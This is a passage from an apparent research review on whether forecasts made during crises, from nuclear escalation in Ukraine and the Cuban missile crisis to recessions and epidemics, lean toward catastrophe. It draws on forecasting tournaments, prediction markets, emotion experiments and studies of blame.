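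| Date in 2022 | Forecaster | Event | Probability | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Samotsvety | Russian nuclear detonation in Ukraine within 12 months | 16% | 1.4% |
| 13 October | Swift Centre, a forecasting group | Hostile detonation in Europe within 6 months | 9% | 1.6% |
| 27 October | Hypermind, a prediction market | Hostile detonation within 2 months | 11% | 5.7% |
| 18 November | Good Judgment, a firm that employs superforecasters | Russian detonation in Ukraine within 12 months | 5% | 0.4% |

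Samotsvety also put the chance of nuclear war spreading beyond Ukraine within a year at 1.6%, about twice its March estimate for a nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia. Unless the events of September justified the whole increase, the later estimate implies that the group's forecast from the second week of the war was too low. Good Judgment's lower figure came a week after Russia withdrew from the city of Kherson, which removed the most feared trigger for nuclear escalation.

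Kherson was also the subject of the most alarming official estimate. The journalist Bob Woodward reported that American intelligence saw a 50% chance that Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled the Russian troops there. The estimate could not be tested, because the Russians left before they were encircled. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) reports that fear of escalation apparently prompted a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow against nuclear use. If that campaign changed Putin's mind, the estimate helped reduce the risk it described.

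No nuclear weapon exploded in Ukraine in the following year. That outcome had an 84% chance under Samotsvety's forecast of 16% and a 95% chance under Good Judgment's forecast of 5%. It is very weak evidence for Good Judgment's forecast over Samotsvety's, with a likelihood ratio of only 1.13 to 1.

### What the Cuban Missile Crisis can't settle

The problem is the same for the Cuban missile crisis, the most dangerous nuclear crisis on record. In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet Union agreed to remove them. *CMC at 60* (Hellman, 2022) collects the very different odds given by the Americans who managed the crisis. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war "somewhere between one out of three and even." The national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put it at one in 100. Douglas Dillon, another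 member of the group that advised Kennedy, recalled that they saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange.

Peace had a 99% chance under Bundy's estimate and between a 50% and 67% chance under Kennedy's. Someone who found the two estimates equally believable before the crisis ended should be between 60% and 66% confident in Bundy's after the peaceful outcome. Rejecting a one-in-three chance of war at the usual 5% significance level would take eight such crises, all ending peacefully, and there has been one.

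These odds aren't quite forecasts made during a crisis either. Kennedy gave his afterwards, and people misremember how worried they were. He and Dillon may also have been estimating the odds of different events, since a war with the Soviet Union needn't have gone nuclear. And Kennedy's fear may have affected the outcome. Historians quoted by Kwong and colleagues describe "hawks" among his advisers, who favored the option most likely to remove the missiles, and "doves," who favored the one with the least risk of nuclear war. Believing the odds were one in three would have given Kennedy good reason to listen to the doves.

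The details of a crisis reveal more about the risk of war than its outcome does. Hellman, in an earlier chapter on nuclear risk, compares the years since 1945 to tosses of a coin that has always landed on the same side. The coin is probably heavily weighted toward peace if it dropped flat every time, but if it sometimes teetered on its edge, the odds were worse than the results suggest. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 historical incidents that might have turned into nuclear war. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren, 2018) uses the record of near misses to estimate that the chance of a nuclear war over 66 years had been above 50%.

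Estimates like Lundgren's depend on how close each incident came to nuclear war, which Kennedy and Bundy disagreed about. An incident that ended safely can also be evidence that the safeguards worked. Near misses therefore narrow the range of reasonable opinion, but forecasters still have to judge individual crises.

### How far apart the experts are

Kwong and colleagues, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, measured the disagreement directly. In 2024 they held three workshops, on escalation between the United States and North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six nuclear specialists, country experts, skilled forecasters and others read short scenarios set in 2029, in which a clash had already killed 25 people. They then estimated the chance of each further step:

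1. 100 more deaths
2. the adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert
3. the adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region
4. the United States uses one
5. the adversary strikes a US state

Participants' estimates of the chance that one China scenario would reach its last step, a nuclear strike on the United States, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the scenario ran once a second, the strike would be expected after eleven seconds by one participant's estimates and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's.

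Much of this disagreement comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps, which turns modest differences at each step into enormous differences in the final estimate. Giving each step a 50% chance yields about 3%, while 10% yields 1 in 100,000 and 1% yields 1 in 10 billion. The estimates from Samotsvety and Scoblic differed by a factor of 15, which is small by comparison.

Many participants stressed how uncertain they were, yet on average they gave a probability of 70% to 75% that an all-out war, if it came, would follow the one route out of sixteen they thought most likely. In every scenario, the participants between them named at least five different routes as the most likely. The epidemic forecasts showed the same overconfidence, but here there was no real crisis to cause it.

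Specialists were no more or less pessimistic than forecasters. In about two-thirds of cases, participants thought a nuclear war was more likely to stop at a lower step than to escalate to a higher one. This is closer to Samotsvety's view of escalation than to Scoblic's, but it is weak support because no participant has seen a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

A larger study did find a gap between specialists and forecasters. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster said 1%. A sample of the American public said 10%.

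The superforecasters' 1% over 20 years averages about 0.05% a year. The Metaculus professionals' 0.35% for the last nine months of 2022 is equivalent to about 0.45% a year, roughly nine times as high, though it covered only a war between the United States and Russia. A crisis bias could explain the gap, but so could a real increase in danger or the fact that the two groups were different people.

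Experts have also given high estimates outside acute crises. In 1997, 11 nuclear experts gave a median 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047, or about 0.7% a year. Specialists in the 2005 Lugar survey gave a 20% chance within ten years.

The American public's fear of nuclear war was higher two years after Russia invaded Ukraine than in the first days of the war. Williams and colleagues cite surveys in which 34% of US adults thought a nuclear war within ten years very or fairly likely on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion, and 67% thought so in February 2024.

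## What do forecasting tournaments show about reactions to alarming news?

Tournament forecasters don't seem to overreact to news in general, and the largest study of how they revise their forecasts found that most changed them slightly too little. Some groups overestimate the chances of unlikely events, while others underestimate them. The main studies pool crisis questions with ordinary ones, so they are better evidence of how people react to news in general than of how they react in the first weeks of a war or a bank run.

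### Scored questions

In a forecasting tournament, organizers post questions with a deadline, such as whether a president will leave office by 1 May. Participants give probabilities, which they can change when they like. Organizers score every forecast once the answer is known, so critics can't base their case on famous failures alone.

Forecasting tournaments usually measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better.

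Tournaments still involve selection, because organizers tend to ask about possible changes that are already in the news. Most of those changes don't happen. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, report that 77% of the project's questions with a clear status quo ended with no change. A newcomer who takes the existence of a question as a warning will therefore tend to overestimate the chance of change.

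The project trained forecasters to start from base rates. For example, they learned to judge the prospects of Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, by starting with the fact that most dictators stay in office for a very long time, and to read the latest news from Syria in that light (Long Now Foundation, 2015, summarizing a talk by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of the project's leaders). Assad stayed in power until December 2024, nine years after the talk.

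### Experts on bombs and borders

Tetlock's earlier study, *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), asked political experts for the probabilities of events one, three and five years ahead. They struggled to beat experts from other fields, and had trouble beating simple extrapolation on questions about changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. The best forecasters, whom Tetlock called "foxes", drew on many ideas instead of one big one. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) cites Tetlock's book for the claim that foreign policy analysts tend to overestimate the chance of a change to the status quo.

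Some of the study's questions looked 25 years ahead, so they couldn't be fully scored until 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored two sets of questions in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would secede.

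| Years ahead | Became a nuclear power | Average forecast error (points) | Border changed or region seceded | Average forecast error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | +2 | 10% | −3 |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | 13% | −1 |
| 25 | 12% | +6 | 23% | −3 |

The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated border changes, so they were not generally biased toward predicting dramatic change. Their 25-year forecasts for nuclear weapons were about one and a half times too high.

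That overestimate depends on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and two of them were on both lists, so five of the 42 answers were positive. Tetlock and colleagues judged Iran the only country whose outcome could plausibly have been different. If it had built a bomb by 2013, there would have been seven positive answers, or 17%, and nearly all of the 25-year overestimate would disappear.

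Forecasters could also choose only multiples of 10% and were told to round very small risks down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers, so this rounding may explain some of the underestimate for borders.

Nuclear specialists were less alarmist than other people, overestimating by 1 point on average compared with 3 for everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues had expected the opposite, since specialists' careers depend on the problem seeming important. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. On questions about borders, specialists did no better than anyone else.

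Forecasts of nuclear weapon use varied more with forecasters' views on deterrence than with their field. In 1997, forecasters who thought nuclear deterrence was fragile gave much higher odds that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, over every period from 10 to 100 years. For the first ten years, specialists gave an average of 5% and non-specialists 13%. The specialists scored better because no such attack happened, but a single one before 2007 would have reversed the ranking.

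The 1988 and 1997 forecasts are a useful comparison for the Lugar survey of 2004–05 because neither was made during an acute crisis over nuclear weapons. Each implied about two new nuclear powers in ten years, and both times there were two. A few years after the September 2001 attacks, the specialists Lugar surveyed gave a median forecast of four in ten years, and there was one. The attacks may have made experts gloomier. But Lugar asked different people a broader question, and the specialists also had a real reason for concern, since North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003.

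The forecasters also tended to expect danger to fade. A risk that stays at 10% in every five-year period adds up to 41% over 25 years. Most people who gave at least 10% for the first five years raised their figures for longer periods by less than a constant risk would imply. Someone who reasons this way will sound more worried about the near future than the distant one, even without a crisis.

### Small steps and large jumps

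Atanasov and colleagues studied 515 Good Judgment volunteers who worked alone on 481 questions, most of them open for a few months. The average person made two forecasts per question, and the second was about 20 percentage points from the first. The project's superforecasters, the top 2% each year, made about five forecasts per question and changed their estimates by 11 points at a time.

The researchers sorted the 515 forecasters into four groups by whether they revised their forecasts more or less often than the median and in larger or smaller steps. They used half of the questions for the sorting and the other half to measure accuracy. Their version of the Brier score runs from 0 to 2, and calibration error is the part of it that comes from the gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened.

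| Style of revising | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent | 0.292 | 0.002 |
| Large, frequent | 0.374 | 0.014 |
| Small, infrequent | 0.394 | 0.010 |
| Large, infrequent | 0.432 | 0.023 |

To test whether forecasters should revise their forecasts less in response to alarming news, Atanasov and colleagues recalculated each person's forecasts as if every revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the final forecasts up to 4% less accurate, while larger ones made them about 0.3% more accurate. The typical volunteer was a little slow to react, since 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones.

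People who revised their forecasts in small steps did so mainly because their first forecasts were more accurate and needed less correction. Those who revised often improved more as the deadline approached. The early advantage of people who revised in small steps may shrink in a sudden crisis, because they have little time to form a good first estimate before they have to revise it in response to news.

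A second test seems to contradict the first. Atanasov and colleagues also compared the total movement in forecasts with the initial uncertainty, the method Augenblick and Rabin used to show that the project's volunteers moved 20% more than they should have. They too found that people moved too much, especially those who took large steps, while those who took small steps came close to the right amount.

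Both results can be true if people start out overconfident. Suppose someone starts at 90% when the evidence supports only 60%, and later moves to 70%. The squared movement is 0.04, but uncertainty has risen from 0.09 to 0.21, so by the test's standard this is too much movement. Yet the forecast should have moved further, because it is still 10 points too high. For crises, this suggests that a big swing in a forecast may reflect a bad first guess more than an overreaction to the latest news.

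The benefit of small steps also came mostly from questions on which nothing happened. On questions with a deadline where the status quo held, the link between small steps and accuracy was about three times as strong as on the rest, where it was too weak to distinguish from chance. Sorting questions by outcome exaggerates such differences, and only 165 people had answered enough of the remaining questions. Still, a forecaster who updates in small steps will look accurate whenever a scare passes, and most scares in the tournament did. Atanasov and colleagues think their findings would hold in more turbulent conditions, since the questions covered the Arab Spring and the Greek debt crisis, but they say that someone should test this.

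The strength of the news probably matters too. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in experiments and market data that people updated too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. A belligerent speech is weak evidence of war, while field hospitals and blood supplies moving to a border are strong evidence. If the same pattern holds in a crisis, forecasts will rise too far after the speech and not far enough after the hospitals arrive. This is hard to check with tournament data, because nobody knows how far a given piece of real news should have moved a forecast.

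### How forecasters treat unlikely events

Most catastrophes are unlikely even in a crisis, so it matters how forecasters treat low probabilities. Overconfident forecasters push their estimates too close to 0% and 100%, so the events they call unlikely happen more often than they expect. Underconfident forecasters stay too close to 50% and overestimate the chance of unlikely events. An underconfident forecaster can therefore look alarmist about rare disasters without being afraid of them.

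Friedman collected 63,130 probability judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials, drawn from more than 40 NATO members and partners. Most questions were about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defense than the rest of the world combined. The officials were very overconfident. Statements they rated 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and statements they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

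They also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever the question proposed. For 280 questions, Friedman gave some people one version and others its opposite, for example whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%, but they added up to 110% on average and exceeded 100% for 244 of the questions.

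This tendency can look like a bias toward catastrophe, but it depends only on how the question is worded. On average, each version drew an answer about 5 points too high. Officials will probably overestimate the chance of war if asked about war, but underestimate it if asked for the chance that peace will hold. Friedman suggests that the habit may help explain why governments inflate threats. In 2002, US analysts focused on whether Iraq wanted some aluminum tubes for enriching uranium, when the tubes were for ordinary rockets. People in a crisis mostly ask about the outcome they fear, so the habit would usually push their estimates of it up.

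The same errors were stronger in a subset of 2,546 forecasts about future events, including whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022, though those questions may have been harder. The officials answered 30 to 40 questions in a quick survey as part of a course, so the results reflect first impressions rather than careful analysis. Reading for two minutes about earlier participants' overconfidence made their answers more accurate.

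Carefully considered forecasts can instead be underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from reports that a Canadian government intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, but their probabilities were too cautious. A simple correction removed most of the error in those probabilities by changing forecasts of 25% to 10%, and forecasts of 10% to zero.

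The analysts were more underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. On the hard questions, they were most underconfident when they rated an event below 50%. If an analyst in this unit called a war "very unlikely" and put it at one in ten, the real chance was probably lower. Caution is a likely reason, since failing to predict a war is worse for an analyst than slightly overestimating its chance.

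Overall, the analysts' average probability was within 1 percentage point of how often the events happened. That doesn't rule out a lean toward bad outcomes, because the events weren't all bad. One forecast, for example, was that distrust would almost certainly keep a country and an armed group from forming a stronger alliance. Mandel and Barnes also left out forecasts with unclear outcomes and those with words such as "could" or "might". A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts that used words such as "likely" and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

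Averaging a group's forecasts can also make them underconfident. According to the Long Now Foundation, Tetlock's team adjusted group averages away from 50%, because when everyone says about 66%, the real chance is probably higher. By the same logic, when everyone says 10%, the real chance is probably lower. So a panel's average forecast of a rare disaster may be too high even if most of its members are not alarmist.

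### Do prediction markets overprice disasters?

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 5 cents implies roughly a 5% chance. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) studied more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi, the first federally licensed prediction market in the United States. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the closing date approached. But cheap contracts paid out far less often than buyers needed to break even after fees, and buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents lost heavily. Buyers of expensive contracts made a small profit.

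Gamblers have long done the same at racetracks, where they bet too much on horses with little chance of winning, a pattern economists call the favorite–longshot bias. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) notes that the size of the bias can change as the outcome approaches, and that a market can be accurate overall and still misprice very unlikely events.

The table compares the markets with the groups above. The Good Judgment figures come from Friedman.

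| Forecasters | Events they thought unlikely | Events they thought likely |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in Friedman's surveys | Rated 10%, true 32% of the time | Rated 90%, true 57% of the time |
| Good Judgment volunteers | No figure given | Rated 95%, happened about 85% of the time |
| Canadian intelligence analysts | Happened less often than forecast | Happened more often than forecast |
| Kalshi traders | Happened less often than prices implied | Happened more often than prices implied |

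Markets therefore probably overprice both unlikely disasters and unlikely good news. If a market price implies a 5% chance of war, war is the longshot and its contract is probably too expensive. If the price implies a 95% chance, peace is the longshot and the price probably understates the chance of war. The error would switch direction as a crisis became more serious, even if nobody's mood changed.

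Prices may also be too high even when many traders don't believe them. Someone who thinks a 3-cent contract is worth 1 cent has to put up 97 cents to make an expected profit of 2 cents, and may wait months for it. Many won't bother, so the price stays where buyers who think the event is more likely have put it. Other buyers may know the odds but enjoy a small chance of a large win. A 3% price on a nuclear attack or a coup may therefore reflect the cost of betting against the event as much as anyone's fear of it.

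The Kalshi contracts cover every kind of event, and most of those events are nothing like disasters. They show that cheap contracts are overpriced on average, but a contract on a frightening event could be more or less overpriced than that.

### Scoring crisis questions separately

None of these studies compares crisis questions with other questions. Mandel and Barnes come closest, finding that analysts were more underconfident on important questions, but an important question can concern a calm situation.

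A tournament platform could use data it already has to mark crisis questions by date and compare the average forecast with how often the events happened, for crisis questions and for the others. If the events happened 15% of the time and forecasters said 20%, the platform would need about 200 independent questions before the gap exceeded the usual margin of error. Many of the questions would concern the same few wars or panics, so collecting enough independent ones would take many years of crises.

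A quicker test would use questions that were already open when a crisis began. When Russia invaded Ukraine, for example, platforms had open questions on subjects the war could hardly affect. If forecasters raised their odds of bad outcomes on those questions in the following week, alarm would be the likely cause. Studying managers whose firms a hurricane had missed follows the same logic, but forecasters have the advantage of stating probabilities.

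### Machine forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as people with strong records, but equally accurate forecasters can make opposite errors. Suppose a disaster has a 20% chance, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 30%. Over many such questions, they will get the same Brier score, though one underestimates the risk and the other overestimates it. Comparing the biases of people and AI systems would therefore require checking the direction of their errors as well as the size.

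The effect of alarming news on forecasts is easier to test in bots than in people, because a person can't forecast the same event once frightened and once calm. A researcher can give a bot the same question in two fresh sessions, only one of which includes reports of an unrelated disaster, and compare the answers. Repeating this many times would average out random variation between sessions, so any remaining difference would be the effect of the disaster reports.

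## Why might a crisis push forecasts up or hold them down?

Fear and vivid images probably raise estimates in a crisis, but they should raise them most in the first weeks, when forecasts of recessions and epidemics are often too low. Forecasters also take in bad news slowly and then expect it to last too long. These two habits, which involve no emotion, better explain why forecasts start mild and later become severe. Forecasters may also publish figures they don't believe, to avoid blame.

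### Ease of recall

People tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. After an attack or a crash, examples come to mind easily. Cato Unbound's *The Path Well Taken* (2009) describes this effect for terrorism, where vivid, memorable images upset people and lead them to overreact to very unlikely dangers.

That account combines memory and feeling, which should have different effects. Remembering an attack should make further attacks seem likelier without changing anyone's estimate of catching flu, while fear could raise both. The November 2001 survey fits the memory explanation better, because people near the World Trade Center gave higher odds than other respondents for terrorism but not for other risks. Fischhoff and colleagues suggest availability as one explanation, but people reasoning calmly about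 likely targets would have given the same answers.

The managers who held extra cash after a hurricane that missed their firms are a clearer case, because the storm gave them no new information. The investors who gave higher odds of a stock market crash after a nearby earthquake seem to have been influenced more by mood, since an earthquake doesn't bring a crash to mind.

Ease of recall should matter most in the first days and weeks, when coverage is heaviest. Relying on recall can also lower forecasts, because people struggle to imagine what they have never seen. For example, the British experts who forecast Covid-19 deaths in April 2020 were all too young to remember the 1918 flu pandemic.

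### Fear and anger

The November 2001 survey was also an experiment on emotion, reported in *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism* (2003) by the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and three colleagues. The team first questioned its panel nine days after the attacks, according to Carnegie Mellon News' *Study Reveals Impact of Fear, Anger on American Perceptions of Terrorism*. About eight weeks later, it randomly assigned 973 people to feel afraid, angry or sad.

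Participants first wrote, in as much detail as they could, about what in the attacks made them feel that emotion most. They then saw a picture and heard an audio clip. For the fear group, these presented a warning about anthrax and bioterrorism; for the anger group, people in an Arab country celebrating the attacks; and for the sadness group, a pregnant woman mourning her husband, who had died in the World Trade Center. Finally, everyone answered the survey's questions about their own risks and the average American's.

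Fear raised the estimates and anger lowered them. The emotions people already felt had the same effects as the induced ones. Women gave higher estimates than men, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap. Across all eight events, women's estimates of their own risk were about 7 percentage points higher, so emotion would account for roughly four to six points, a small part of the total error. The Washington Post's *More Afraid Than We Should Be* (2003) reports that people put the average American's chance of being directly affected by an attack at 48%, more than twice the chance they gave themselves. Estimating the average American's risk is closer to what forecasters do, since they estimate a country's risk and not their own.

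One weakness of the experiment is that the fear group's clip warned about bioterrorism, which may have raised their estimates by reminding them of a danger as well as by frightening them. But a later summary in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* notes that the angry group also gave lower estimates than the fearful group for routine risks the clip didn't mention, which suggests that emotion affected the estimates.

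The other weakness is that no group was left in a neutral mood, so the gap between the fearful and the angry could come from fear raising estimates, anger lowering them, or both. *Bush v. Bin Laden* (Mandel and Vartanian, 2010) cites a study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues in which fear went with higher estimates of the risk of death, while anger made no difference. Mandel and Vartanian's own test included a neutral group. They showed 120 Toronto students a clip from a frightening film, a clip from an infuriating one or a film of abstract shapes, then asked them to rate how much of a threat either Osama bin Laden or George W. Bush posed. The clips changed the students' moods but had no significant effect on their ratings. The test could have missed a modest effect, because each mood had only about 40 students and they gave ratings from 1 to 7 instead of probabilities. An experiment in *Fear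 From Afar, Not So Risky After All* also induced fear and anger and found no overall difference in risk estimates.

Fear probably raises the public's estimates by a few points, and less reliably than the 2001 result suggests. Its effect should be greatest at the start of a crisis, such as the first week of a war or an epidemic, when it is unclear how certain or controllable events are. In *Beyond valence*, Lerner summarizes earlier laboratory work in which fearful and angry people gave different odds for events whose certainty and controllability were ambiguous, but not for events where both were clear.

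None of these experiments tested professional forecasters. The nearest evidence is the study of stock analysts who worked near terrorist attacks, which suggests that professionals can be affected too.

### Why forecasts lag behind the news

Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that individual economic forecasters typically overreact to news while the consensus, the average forecast, underreacts. For example, suppose a wave of factory closures should raise everyone's unemployment forecast by 1 point. If four out of ten forecasters notice it and raise their forecasts by 1.5 points, while the other six change nothing, the average rises by only 0.6 points. The consensus stays too low until the news reaches the other forecasters.

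Forecasters may also be attached to their previous forecast, perhaps because a large change looks like an admission of error. Suppose a forecaster starts at 20 deaths and moves only halfway to each new figure the evidence supports. If those figures are 60, 100, 50 and 20, the forecasts will be 40, 70, 60 and 40. The first two are too low and the last two too high, and this habit alone produces that pattern whenever a crisis turns around unexpectedly.

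Forecasters' reluctance to disagree with colleagues has a similar effect. Suppose being wrong alone hurts a forecaster's reputation five times as much as being wrong with everyone else. If colleagues expect no recession, predicting one makes sense only if the forecaster thinks it is more than 83% likely. Someone who privately gives it a 60% chance will stay with the group. Once the group has turned gloomy, forecasters have the same reason to stay gloomy after the evidence improves.

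Both habits make forecasters underreact to their own news, but individuals typically overreact, which is evidence against these habits as the main explanation. However, Angeletos and colleagues found that although individuals overreacted when forecasting inflation, they underreacted when forecasting unemployment, though less than the consensus did. Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project also revised their forecasts slightly too little. Some of the apparent overreaction may also be random error.

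A long calm record also holds early forecasts down. If a severe epidemic has a 2% chance of starting each year, there is a 67% chance that 20 years of data will contain none. A forecaster relying on that record will rate the danger too low. If an epidemic starts the next year, the record will contain one in 21 years, which suggests a risk of nearly 5%, more than twice the true figure. The record also limits how bad a forecaster expects an outbreak to get, as it would have with Ebola in 2014.

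### Expecting bad news to last

Angeletos and colleagues conclude that slow learning and over-extrapolation together best explain why forecasts of unemployment and inflation are too mild at first and too severe later. Over-extrapolation means expecting the latest trend to continue for longer than it does. Slow learning alone would not be enough, because a forecaster who noticed a shock late but knew how quickly such shocks fade would not go on to overshoot. They also compared each panel's forecasts for nearer and more distant quarters, and found more direct evidence that forecasters expected shocks to fade more slowly than they actually did.

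Suppose a shock puts a million people out of work, and a fifth of the remaining effect fades each quarter, but forecasters think only a tenth does. In the quarter the shock hits, 40% of the panel take it into account, rising to 70%, 90% and 100% over the next three quarters. The table gives the panel's average forecast for three quarters ahead.

| Quarter of forecast | Forecast of extra unemployed | Outcome | Error |
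|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the shock | 290,000 | 510,000 | −220,000 |
| One quarter later | 410,000 | 410,000 | 0 |
| Two quarters later | 420,000 | 330,000 | +90,000 |
| Three quarters later | 370,000 | 260,000 | +110,000 |

The second forecast is right only because the two errors cancel. If the damage fades by just 5% a quarter, as it might in a severe recession, the same forecasters will still underestimate it by about 15% after all of them have noticed the shock. This may be why economists are still too optimistic a year into a deep recession.

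Over-extrapolation also explains much of the Ebola overshoot and the overshoots near Covid-19 peaks, since many of those models projected the latest growth rate forward. It makes forecasts too high when a rise is about to end and too low when a decline is about to end, so it biases them toward catastrophe only near a peak.

### One rule for ordinary and extreme news

Forecasters may be too mild after some shocks and too severe after others because they treat all news the same way. Larsen-Hallock, Rej and Thesmar (2022), in *Expectations Formation with Fat-tailed Processes*, compared 63,601 consensus forecasts of company sales growth with the actual results. Analysts tended to change their forecasts too little over the previous year when the changes were small or moderate, and too much when they were very large. The pattern held inside and outside the United States and in most industries.

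Their explanation is that sales growth has a lasting part and a temporary part, and the temporary part occasionally produces enormous shocks, such as a one-off contract or a factory fire. A very large change is therefore probably temporary, while an ordinary one is more likely to last. The best forecast would assume that a good share of an ordinary change will last but little of an extreme one, but analysts seem to assume the same share for both.

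Suppose 30% of an ordinary drop in growth carries over into the next year and none of an extreme drop does. An analyst who needs a single figure for both chooses 20%.

| Drop in sales growth this year | Analyst's forecast for next year | Right forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 2 points below normal | 3 points below normal | Too mild by 1 |
| 50 points | 10 points below normal | Normal | Too severe by 10 |

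Because forecasters apply one figure to all news, they overreact to extreme news and underreact to ordinary news. The 20% is a compromise fitted to the whole record, and a few extreme cases pull it below the right figure for ordinary news. When Larsen-Hallock and colleagues simulated a world without rare large shocks, forecasters using one simple rule made almost no predictable errors.

This can be consistent with the finding by Augenblick and his co-authors that people update too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence. A huge drop in sales can be weak evidence about next year because it is probably temporary. Forecasters seem to confuse the size of a surprise with its value as evidence.

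The sales study may explain why official output forecasts in April 2020 were too gloomy within weeks of the shock, while forecasts in ordinary slumps start out too mild. A lockdown is about as extreme as economic news gets, and much of the damage was temporary. If so, whether a forecast overshoots depends more on the size of the shock than on how long ago it began.

The study is a limited guide to catastrophes. It measures changes over a full year, so it can't show how forecasts move within a crisis. It found overreaction to very good news as well as very bad news. The rebound after terrible years appears only among companies that survived them. Correct forecasts of collapse are left out, because the collapsed companies have no later sales to compare with the forecasts. Epidemics also differ from sales, because an extreme early rise in cases is more likely to continue than to reverse.

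### Blame and the published figure

Forecasters who are blamed more for a missed disaster than for a false alarm have reason to publish a higher number than they believe. Suppose a modeler accurately believes that an epidemic will kill 100, 200, 300 or any other multiple of 100 up to 1,000 people, all equally likely. An honest modeler would publish the average, 550. But if critics assign one unit of blame for each death below the forecast and three for each death above it, publishing 550 brings an expected 500 units of blame. A modeler with the same beliefs who wanted to minimize blame would publish 800, which brings an expected 370 units.

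A researcher who saw only the published figures would find an average overshoot of 250 deaths and might conclude that the modeler was alarmed. The overshoot shrinks as uncertainty falls. If the possible tolls ranged only from 510 to 600 in steps of 10, the best figure for avoiding blame would be 580, which is 25 above the average. Blame should therefore inflate forecasts most at the start of a crisis, when the range is widest.

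McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, tested how people assign blame for terrorist attacks. Princeton students said they would blame the government more for failing to stop an attack with a hijacked airliner than one with a truck bomb (3.5 versus 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 6), even though they thought the truck bomb was more likely.

The researchers then surveyed 293 members of a society of decision analysts, people trained to weigh outcomes by their probability. Some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, and the others rated how likely each attack was. Everyone then rated how high a budget priority the Department of Homeland Security should give to preventing each attack. On average, priority had a correlation of 0.63 with blame and 0.23 with likelihood. Analysts with doctorates and at least ten years' experience showed the same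 pattern.

This doesn't show that the analysts were trying to avoid blame. When McGraw and colleagues ran a further study with members of the public, the link between blame and budgets mostly disappeared once they controlled for how severe or upsetting each attack would be. People may simply want to prevent the worst attacks and also blame the government most for them.

When the researchers showed people a ranking of how likely the attacks were, participants shifted their budget priorities toward the likelier attacks but didn't change their judgments of blame. A forecaster who gave a disaster a 1% chance therefore can't count on the public to accept afterward that it was unlikely, and may be blamed, as the scientists tried after the L'Aquila earthquake were.

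McGraw and colleagues measured budgets and blame, not forecasts, so we can only infer how far blame inflates published forecasts. The Canadian intelligence analysts gave unlikely events too high a probability, which is consistent with that effect. Researchers could test it by asking officials for anonymous forecasts, scoring them for accuracy, and comparing them with the forecasts the same officials publish. A difference between the two would show that incentives affect what officials publish, while forecasts that were too high in both would show that officials mistakenly believe the risk is greater than it is.

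Forecasters can also have reasons to keep a forecast low. An official may play down a danger to avoid causing a bank run or a panic, as Ukraine's leaders did before the invasion. An economist may suffer more for being alone in predicting a recession that never comes than for missing one that everyone else missed too. Whether a forecast is pushed up or down depends on who would blame the forecaster and for what.

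### Which explanations fit the record?

Fear, ease of recall and blame should all be strongest at the start of a crisis. If they were the main influences on forecasts, forecasts would usually start too severe and then move closer to the outcome. Some forecasts followed that pattern, but many did the reverse.

| Forecasts | Error | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment after ordinary shocks | Too mild, then too severe | Slow learning, then over-extrapolation |
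| Growth in severe recessions | Too mild, even after a year | Slow learning, and damage that outlasts the usual |
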